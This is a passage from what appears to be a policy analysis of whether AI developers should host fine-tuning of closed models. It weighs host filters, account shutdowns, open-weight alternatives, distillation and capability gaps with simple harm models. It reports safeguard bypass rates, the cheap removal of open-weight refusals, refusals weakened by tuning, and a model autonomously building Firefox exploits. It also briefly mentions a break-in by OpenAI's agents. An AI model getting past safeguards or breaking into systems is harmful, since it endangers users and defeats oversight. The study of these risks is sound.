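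A host must also apply its best filters to the models that customers tune. OpenAI introduced live classification of risky requests with GPT-5, but the models it listed for tuning in late 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were older. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but the checks it describes are tests done before deployment. Its public documents therefore don't establish that a tuned GPT-4.1 had the same live protection as an untuned GPT-5.

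### What a host can shut off

A host can act against one customer without affecting others. If a check fails, the host can reject the training job or keep the tuned model out of service. If it discovers misuse later, it can disable that model or close the account.

For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI restricts access in stages. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. It can act sooner against an individual end user, first by delaying answers while it runs more checks and then by blocking that person's code from its models. A week gives an honest business time to find the user responsible, but it also gives a malicious business time to keep trying.

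A host can also retire the base model, which disables every version that customers have tuned from it. *OpenAI's Deprecations*, the company's list of models due for retirement, sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. If safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown, OpenAI gives as much notice as it reasonably can.

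In April 2026 OpenAI announced that on October 23 it would remove tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. It cited reliability and a simpler choice for developers, not misuse. As the host, OpenAI could set one end date for every tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model in Qi and colleagues' experiment, whereas Meta cannot do this for the Llama model tuned in the same experiment.

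Withdrawing a base model also disrupts every honest customer who has built on it, so a host will usually prefer to repair its filters. Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days of learning about a new attack. Training a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one or two hours, but deploying it can take days. If an attack exposes a more basic weakness, fixing it may take weeks or months.

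The quick repairs can work well. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing into an older and a newer half, then trained a classifier on variations of the attacks in the older half. The success rate of the attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On one set of advanced biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

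The filter is outside the model, so a host can apply such a repair to all its tuned models at once. Better refusal training would be harder to apply to them because each customer's model was tuned from a particular version of the base model. The host would have to tune each one again from the improved version or persuade the customer to switch.

A host can fix a problem only after learning of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually patch their safeguards against an attack once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Anthropic offers rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal attacks on its weapons filters. It also runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past traffic, where they don't have to keep up with a live conversation.

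### What withdrawal cannot undo

After a developer closes an account, its owner can still use any working attack code or answers to laboratory problems they already got from the model.

A banned customer who had saved enough answers could also use them to train an open-weight model to imitate the closed one, a technique called distillation. OpenAI describes this technique in its customer guide for developers who want a smaller model for one task. The copy would probably cover only a narrow range of tasks, but the host could not monitor or withdraw it.

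The worst case is theft of the weights, which would give the thief the equivalent of an open-weight model, with none of the host's controls. Anthropic considers theft unlikely and believes its security would make it very hard for the vast majority of attackers. A provider that hosts fine-tuning has to protect the tuned versions as well as the original.

### How much depends on the time to detection

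Since a host cannot take back its answers, the harm it prevents depends on whether it acts before the attacker has what they need. Suppose that misuse requires $T$ days of access, that the host takes $m$ days on average to detect and stop it, and that detection is equally likely on every day. If a share $p$ of attackers get a harmful model past the checks before deployment, the share who also finish using it is

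$$q = p\,e^{-T/m}$$

Egler and colleagues' auditor missed about 44% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, so $p = 0.44$ is a reasonable illustrative value. The other values are invented.

| Access needed | Host takes 3 days on average | Host takes 10 days | Host takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| 10 days | 2% | 16% | 32% |
| 60 days | almost 0% | 0.1% | 6% |

For a one-day attack, cutting the average detection time from thirty days to three lowers the success rate only from 43% to 32%. For a sixty-day project, almost any regular monitoring makes success unlikely. A careful attacker would be harder to detect than the formula assumes, so the formula overstates how well monitoring stops long projects.

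How quickly a host must respond depends on the kind of misuse. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It also expects effective public methods of bypassing its filters to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, which would make steady help hard to get. Hacking can be much faster, because a model may find and exploit a flaw within hours. A ban a week later would come too late, so the host has to block those requests as they arrive.

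Anthropic is less sure about weapons than this comparison suggests. It acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan within a few days and then carry it out over months without the model. In that case only those few days of access would matter, and a host that monitored well but acted slowly would give little protection against either threat.

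## Where customers and attackers go when hosted fine-tuning ends

Closing a fine-tuning service reduces harm only if the people who lose it do less damage with whatever they use next. The best real case to examine is OpenAI, which is now closing its service, but the company gave commercial reasons and nobody appears to have counted where its customers went. There is even less evidence about attackers, though it suggests that hackers can already do serious work with open-weight models they haven't tuned.

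### How OpenAI closed its service

OpenAI closed the service in stages, starting with organisations that had never used it. It first planned to let active customers start new jobs until January 6, 2027, but Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since moved the date up to December 15, 2026.

Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model, which will happen soon for most of them. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI announced in October that it would shut down four more base models along with their tuned versions. OpenAI gave no reason for the decision and only three months' notice, half of what it promises in its policy.

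| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | The same applies to organisations that have not used a tuned model for 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stop working |
| December 15, 2026 | Nobody can start a new self-serve job |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working, with their tuned versions |

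A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will therefore have it for about a month.

The closure affected fairly old models, since the GPT-5 family was never on the public list of tunable models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one customer complained that only o4-mini was open to reinforcement fine-tuning. If that was right, reinforcement fine-tuning ended in practice when o4-mini was withdrawn in October. GPT-4.1 already trailed the best open-weight models by late 2025, so an attacker who lost access to it in 2026 could switch to one of those without losing general ability.

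OpenAI ended fine-tuning for new users first, so after May an attacker who wanted to tune one of its models needed an account that had already tuned one. The closure acted as a crude form of vetting, though OpenAI did not present it that way.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained its decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. None of these reasons concerns safety. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer suspected that the company wanted to save money and another thought it was short of computing power, but neither offered evidence. There is no good basis for treating the closure as a judgement that hosted fine-tuning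 was too dangerous.

### What rival providers still offer

OpenAI's withdrawal left other closed models available for fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, and that Amazon still offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. However, the Claude model on offer in late 2025 was Claude 3 Haiku, which was old and small.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced on its Foundry blog that current customers could continue to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini through Microsoft (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). It had already promised to keep running tuned models for a time after retiring their base models. A business with an existing Microsoft account could therefore lose its tuned GPT-4o at OpenAI and still use one at Microsoft, subject to Microsoft's checks instead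 of OpenAI's.

Some providers specialise in tuning open-weight models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises supervised and reinforcement training of Qwen, GLM and Kimi, in which customers write the training procedure and own the resulting model. A customer who switches from a closed model to such a provider is still using hosted training, so the provider could inspect the data and the tuned model until the customer moves the weights elsewhere.

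### Where honest customers go

Many customers can probably manage without fine-tuning, as OpenAI expects. They can put instructions and examples in the prompt, or have software retrieve relevant documents and add them to it. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss, of the monitoring company Arize, who thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as Cursor, train models more than ever, while everyone else now improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model without changing its weights. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells products for the second approach, so the article may make the shift look neater than it is.

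Moving to a newer model also has drawbacks. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for the models it will retire in January. Digital Matters notes that Luna costs less per token than any of them but reasons before answering by default, which can make it slower and more expensive overall. A slower general model may be a poor substitute for a small one that a firm had tuned to sort messages quickly.

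The companies that do still train models have good reasons to use open weights. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of American firms that use Chinese models. They found that businesses chose these models because they were cheap, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. The committees examined three companies in detail:

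- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Another, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes as fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).
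- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

These firms said they chose open-weight models for price and quality. OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning did not prompt the choice, since the committees opened their investigation in April, before OpenAI announced it. The cases show that open weights are a practical alternative for a large business that wants its own model. But they are a selected sample, which the committees call "illustrative, not exhaustive", and the chairmen were arguing for American models to replace Chinese ones.

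Smaller firms can also move to open-weight models. In Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, an executive at the marketing company WPIC says the company downloaded Qwen and Kimi and tuned them on its own infrastructure with 15 years of sales data. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face by March. Many are presumably compressed copies rather than retrained models, but the number gives some idea of how common modification is.

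Outsiders will find it hard to measure how many customers make this move. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them, so neither would appear in sales figures. Customers who leave may also be slow to return. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

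### Accidents after the move

Closing a hosted fine-tuning service can increase or reduce accidental weakening of models' refusals, depending on how many customers switch to open-weight models and how many switch to prompting. Customers who fine-tune open-weight models may weaken refusals by accident with no provider checking, whereas prompting doesn't change the weights.

Let $a_h$ be the expected yearly harm from lost refusals when a typical customer tunes with the host, and $a_o$ the same harm when that customer tunes an open-weight model alone. If a share $w$ of the host's customers move to tuning alone and the rest turn to prompting, the closure changes accidental harm per customer by

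$$\Delta A = w\,a_o - a_h$$

Suppose the host's checks prevent nine out of ten accidents, so that $a_h$ is a tenth of $a_o$. Closing the service then increases accidents if more than a tenth of its customers switch to tuning open-weight models themselves. If the checks prevent no accidents, $a_h$ equals $a_o$ and closing the service cannot increase accidents. Fraser and colleagues' trial of GPT-4o-mini fits the first case better, but it covered only one hosted model.

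Even a small drop in refusals can matter in a busy product. If a support assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day and one in 10,000 contains a harmful request, it receives eight such requests a day. If it complies with 0.3% of them, it gives one harmful answer about every six weeks. At 16.1%, the rate that Llama-2-7b-Chat reached after training on the harmless Alpaca dataset, it gives more than one a day. Llama 2 is an old and small model, and a company like Airbnb may well test what it deploys, but whether to test is now up to the company. Running the model on American servers keeps customers' data out of China but doesn't make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.

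Some of the difference exists before any tuning. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, as released, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. The formula omits this difference because it assumes customers who switch to prompting use a model as well guarded as the one they left.

### What attackers use

Most public evidence on which models criminals choose comes from single cases. The House Homeland Security Committee describes one from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports that the committee cites, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), powered by a DeepSeek model.

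The state-linked hackers whom OpenAI cut off in 2024 had used a closed model through ordinary access. Neither case involved a tuned closed model. Two cases are too few to show what most attackers do, and published cases probably understate the use of open-weight models and miss most private tuning of them. A closed developer can watch for misuse on its own servers and publish what it finds, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model may leave no trace of which model it was.

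Attackers can strip the safety controls from open-weight models and tune them (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026), but they may no longer need to do either. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits. In simulated tests of its successor, GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Attackers also have less need to train the model for skill, because Zhipu did some of that training before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 in security work, then held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

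The House committee estimates that an attacker can remove the remaining safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing, which is a minor expense for a criminal group.

All this suggests that $k$, the share of stopped attackers who give up, is low for hacking. A competent hacker banned by a host can switch to a capable model that needs no training. Novices may be more likely to give up, since some would have chosen a hosted service because it was easy. There is less evidence about biological weapons. GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive questions, so an attacker might still have to remove refusals, and the alternative may also be less capable than the hosted model.

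### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

The best test of what an attacker can do without tuning is Epoch AI's set of experiments with GLM-5.3, summarized in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The experiments concerned the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser in the source code before it ships them. It describes them there as ordinary improvements, as KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains, but a skilled reader can work out which flaw a change repairs and attack browsers that still have it.

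The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a copy of the current Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. Working alone, the model picked out the changes that mattered for security, chose which flaws to use and built a web page to exploit them. Loading the page was enough for it to read a file from the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

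GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, the published fix was not enough by itself, so the model also used a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw, and Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159 on October 27.

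An attacker starting from nothing would pay more than $1,000. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic offline test environment, which is about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal would not need everything that a careful experiment needs, and after the first success the cost of the next would fall towards $1,000.

The attack involved no tuning. GLM-5.3 already had the skill and did not refuse. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise and ran the model on other companies' servers, including Zhipu's own. Whatever safeguards those companies had did not react. A hosted fine-tuning service would have given a criminal nothing essential for this attack.

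Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, but none of them worked. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a more capable open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed. Access to a stronger closed model could add harm against a target that the open-weight model failed to breach, if a customer could train away the closed model's refusals and get its answers past the host's filters.

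The experiment also did not carry out a crime. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and that finding an exploit is only one of several steps. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that one defender, Hugging Face, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

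### Lambert's argument about an open Mythos

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has gone further and argued that "the world would have been more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability. He observed that autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that there was little public evidence of much change. He expected a Mythos leak to cause more security incidents, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than suddenly raising the risk.

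Lambert was answering people who, in his view, had made a falsifiable prediction. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to find many unknown flaws in almost all software, and chaos to follow. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable, but says the chaos has so far been limited to the people who run large digital products.

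A run of serious disclosures followed in late October, including critical flaws in PHP and GitLab and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On October 30 Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and that he was no expert in cybersecurity. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

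Lambert's comparison, even after his second thoughts, doesn't account for what defenders did in the roughly five months between the releases of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders to whom Anthropic gave early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If Mythos had been released openly in April, those flaws would still have been unknown. The restriction that Lambert thinks was unnecessary may therefore partly explain why September was calm. How much it explains depends on how many of the flaws had been fixed by then, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer.

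A month without a disaster is also weak evidence on its own. If disasters occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, and outsiders notice a share $v$ of them and trace them to the model, the chance of seeing none in $t$ years is

$$P(\text{none seen}) = e^{-\lambda v t}$$

The table assumes that outsiders notice every disaster ($v = 1$).

| Average rate of disasters | None seen in one month | None seen in three months |
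|---|---|---|
| one a month | 37% | 5% |
| one a year | 92% | 78% |
| one in ten years | 99% | 98% |

One quiet month is some evidence against a rate of one disaster a month, and three quiet months would be strong evidence. Neither does much to distinguish one disaster a year from one every ten years, a difference that matters greatly for policy. If outsiders trace only half the disasters to the model, there is about a one-in-five chance of three quiet months even at a rate of one disaster a month. The formula also assumes a steady rate, but attackers need time to learn what a new model can do.

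Whether a disaster followed GLM-5.3's release also depends on what counts as one. The South Korean bank breaches happened within about six weeks of the release, but with a different open-weight model. They might count for someone who expected more and larger break-ins, but not for someone who expected power cuts. The October disclosures are just as ambiguous. People often find and report flaws before any criminal uses them, so a surge in disclosures may reflect harder work by defenders. Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as "the system working".

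Even if Lambert is right about Mythos, his argument concerns one level of hacking ability at one time. It gives a developer some reason to think that fine-tuning access to a model no better than GLM-5.3 would add little harm, but it doesn't extend to stronger models or to biology, where there is no patch to release once the damage is visible.

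## How the answer changes with the size of the gap

The harm that hosted fine-tuning adds depends heavily on how much more an attacker can do with a tuned closed model than with a tuned open-weight one. Running the earlier formula at several gaps shows how quickly the answer changes:

$$\Delta H = s\,[\,q(H_c - H_o) - (1-q)\,k\,H_o\,]$$

All the numbers here are invented. As in the earlier example, half of the attackers try the service ($s = 0.5$), a fifth of those get through ($q = 0.2$), a tenth of those stopped give up ($k = 0.1$), and attackers with open-weight models alone do 10 units of harm a year ($H_o = 10$). Suppose also that the harm attackers can do doubles with every six months of lead. With a gap of $g$ months,

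$$H_c = 10 \times 2^{g/6}$$

| Gap | $H_c$ | Harm added by attackers who get through | Harm avoided because some give up | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 months | 14.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 0 |
| 6 months | 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| 12 months | 40 | 3.0 | 0.4 | +2.6 |

The gap in the table is the lead over open-weight models held by the closed model that customers can tune. That model may be well behind the developer's best. If customers could tune the best one, the measured hacking lags of roughly four to seven months would give values between +0.2 and +0.8.

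### Which assumptions drive the result

Setting $\Delta H$ to zero gives the gap at which hosting stops reducing harm and starts adding it. If harm doubles with every $D$ months of lead, that gap is

$$g^* = D \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{k(1-q)}{q}\right)$$

Neither $s$ nor $H_o$ appears, because they affect only the size of the change. The other three values matter a great deal. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the others fixed.

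| Assumption | Break-even gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.9 months |
| Harm doubles every 3 months of lead | 1.5 months |
| Harm doubles every 12 months of lead | 5.8 months |
| The host lets half of the attackers through | 0.8 months |
| The host lets one in twenty through | 9.2 months |
| Three in ten stopped attackers give up | 6.8 months |
| No stopped attacker gives up | 0 |

A host with very good filters could therefore offer fine-tuning at a gap where a careless host would add harm. But few hackers who are blocked seem to give up, so the break-even gap for hacking may be much shorter than three months.

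The weakest assumption is that harm grows smoothly with the gap. Nobody has measured how much more harm attackers do with a model six months newer, and harm could barely increase for one crime but jump suddenly for another.

### A dangerous skill inside a short gap

Suppose that a closed model gains a skill that open-weight models lack for the next three months, and that attackers who have it do six times as much harm. $H_c$ is then 60, while $H_o$ stays at 10. The service adds harm at a rate of 4.6 units a year, or about 1.15 over the three months. With smooth growth, a three-month gap adds almost no harm, so the same lag can lead to very different amounts of added harm.

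Such jumps have occurred on hacking tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes CyScenarioBench, a test of long operations on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3, released in July, has since done the same. For perhaps half a year, only closed models could do any of these tasks. The strongest closed models still carry out such operations more reliably.

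A developer can miss a jump in capability if it relies on tests that have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Claude Mythos Preview looked similar at first partly because both scored near the maximum on many tests. Harder tests later showed that Mythos was much better at developing exploits. Both models are closed, but the same mistake could make an open-weight model seem to have caught up with a closed one.

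Usually the developer won't know whether its lead contains a dangerous skill. Let $p$ be the chance that it does, and suppose that otherwise the lead gives attackers nothing. The expected change is

$$4.6p - 0.4(1-p)$$

which is positive once $p$ exceeds 8%. So a developer who is 90% sure that its lead is harmless would still expect the service to add harm, on these numbers.

When open-weight models gain the same skill, $H_o$ rises to 60 and the service no longer gives attackers an advantage. If a tenth of the attackers stopped by the service still gave up, hosting would reduce harm by 2.4 units a year, because each attacker who gave up would otherwise have done more damage. If none gave up, hosting would make no difference. Either way, the spread of the skill through open weights adds about 50 units of harm a year, far more than the developer's decision about its own service could.

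### Four situations for a developer

A developer can avoid a gap by letting customers tune only models that open-weight ones have already matched. By late 2025, open-weight models had roughly matched OpenAI's tunable models on general ability. Withholding OpenAI's models from tuning would have done little for safety, unless they were still ahead in some dangerous skill that the general tests did not show.

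If the gap is short and contains no dangerous jump in capability, the net effect of allowing fine-tuning is too close to zero for anyone to be confident whether it is positive or negative. Which it is may depend on how good the host's filters are. The benefits to customers, or the harm from fine-tuning that accidentally weakens a model's refusals, could easily matter more than deliberate misuse.

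If the gap is short but includes a dangerous skill, withholding fine-tuning prevents real harm only until open-weight models gain that skill. The developer could keep its newest model out of its tuning service until then. Honest customers would wait a few months, and a permanent ban would prevent little more harm.

The case for withholding fine-tuning is strongest when the gap is wide, because the added harm is large and lasts as long as the gap does. At a twelve-month gap, though, filters that let through a twentieth of attackers instead of a fifth lower the added harm from 2.6 units to about 0.3. A developer who can show that its filters work that well on tuned models has a much better case for hosting fine-tuning.

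### Hacking, biology and ordinary fraud

For ordinary fraud, a better model probably adds little. Open-weight models already write fluent messages in many languages, and a fraudster still has to find victims and move the money. If harm doubles with every five years of lead, a six-month gap raises $H_c$ from 10 to only 10.7, and the result is −0.3. If no stopped fraudster gives up, the result is +0.07. Neither figure would justify taking a useful service away from honest customers.

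Hacking is more sensitive to the gap because an attack may fail until a model can complete the hardest step. Kimi K3 never completed that step in the exploit tests that NIST reported. Defenders can also patch software weaknesses, so a few months' delay can permanently prevent attacks.

A short gap may or may not be dangerous in biology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that a biological attack takes much more than information, because the attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. If one of these is the real obstacle, a better model changes little and $H_c$ stays close to $H_o$. But a model that could supply the missing know-how might cause the kind of jump that makes a short gap dangerous, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people.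 No lag in months has been published for biology, so a developer has little basis for assuming that the chance of such a jump is below 8%.

### What a delay is worth

In July 2026 AISI described open-weight models' lag in hacking ability as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. It noted that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences.

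The policy analyst Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this window an "adaptation buffer". She argues that nobody can restrict access to a fixed level of ability for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once someone has reached it. A rule for frontier models can keep applying only to the largest training runs, but a rule meant to keep everyone from a model that can help a novice attack a power grid has to cover more people and machines each year. She therefore favours modest delays combined with urgent work on defences.

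*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls that work "adaptation", meaning a reduction in the harm expected when a given ability has spread to a given extent.

A simple calculation shows when a delay prevents harm. Let $T_a$ be the month in which attackers get a new skill, $T_d$ the month in which defenders finish fixing the weaknesses it exploits, and $h$ the harm per month in between. The total is

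$$h \times \max(0,\ T_d - T_a)$$

Suppose attackers with the skill do 4 units of harm a month until defenders finish the fixes, which take six months. If defenders start when the closed model appears and attackers get the skill at the same time, the total is 24 units. If attackers get it three months later, the total is 12. But if defenders start only when attackers get the skill, the total is 24 either way, and the delay just postpones the harm.

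Attackers can also postpone harm. A criminal who breaks into one company after another loses three months of crime and may never make it up, whereas someone planning a single attack may carry it out three months later. The 1.15 units in the threshold example count as prevented only to the extent that attackers don't make up for the lost time.

Only some defences can be put in place within a few months. A software company can find and patch flaws in that time, but Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies lack the capacity to defend themselves. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Much of this work takes years, so three extra months will help only if it is already well under way.

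The window can also shrink without warning. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, defenders were promised a head start. In May 2026 Axios wrote that this head start was disappearing faster than expected, because GPT-5.5 had come close to matching Mythos Preview within a month. But GPT-5.5 was also closed, so OpenAI could still monitor its users. Toner adds that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no window.

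Better forecasts also lengthen the window by letting defenders start earlier. AISI similarly says in its December results that the gap gives advance notice of when frontier abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections.

Withholding hosted fine-tuning protects only part of this preparation time. In the example, it would delay only the tenth of attackers ($s \times q$) who would otherwise get the closed model's skill early through the service. The other nine tenths would wait for open weights in any case. A complete ban could also hinder defenders who want to tune the best model to find flaws. A developer could instead offer tuning to vetted defenders first, which would keep most attackers out while the defenders worked.

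### How distillation narrows the gap

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps open-weight developers catch up. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They built 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

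In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

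The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. At least some of the dates must be wrong, though this doesn't disprove the main accusation.

China rejects the accusation. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. Chen and Li also object that the agencies provided no evidence.

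The commerce ministry had made a more specific argument in July, saying that its critics ignored how soon Chinese models come out after American ones (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET). Kimi K3 appeared on July 16, about five weeks after Claude Fable 5. That is too short a time to build a whole model from Fable's answers, which counts against distillation as the main source of Kimi K3's ability. But Moonshot may have had time to use those answers in the last stages of training.

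Sources also disagree about how much distillation narrows the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Developers also can't distill a closed model until they can query it, so distillation can shorten the lag but is unlikely to remove it.

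### Computing power, withheld weights and unreleased models

More efficient training can spread an ability without closing the gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given ability, and a performance effect, in which each developer gets more from the same spending. The largest investors are therefore likely to stay ahead while everyone improves. AISI's December results fit this pattern, since the hacking gap was broadly unchanged while open-weight models were much more capable than before.

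Limits on computing power could widen the gap, though probably not permanently. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that such controls may influence when an ability becomes available rather than whether it does. On November 16, 2026, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. But distillation may offset part of the effect, and restricted chips can still get through. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to export-controlled Nvidia chips.

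Open-weight developers can widen the gap by filtering out dangerous training data, as Moonshot tried to do, or by keeping their weights private. But one cautious company cannot do much alone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that another company can freely publish a model the first considered too dangerous to release. If the best open-weight model is three months behind the frontier and the second-best is five months behind, withholding the best one widens the gap by at most two months.

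A closed developer's unreleased models extend its private lead, but customers can't tune them and outsiders can't distil them. The gap that matters for hosted tuning grows only when the developer makes such a model tunable. If it releases the model for ordinary use without tuning, rivals can start to train their own models on its answers, and the gap may begin to close before any customer has tuned it.

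### Whether withholding the service affects the gap

Withholding hosted fine-tuning would do little to stop distillation as the US agencies describe it, because none of the routes they list requires a tuned model. Those routes are ordinary APIs, cloud providers, resellers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

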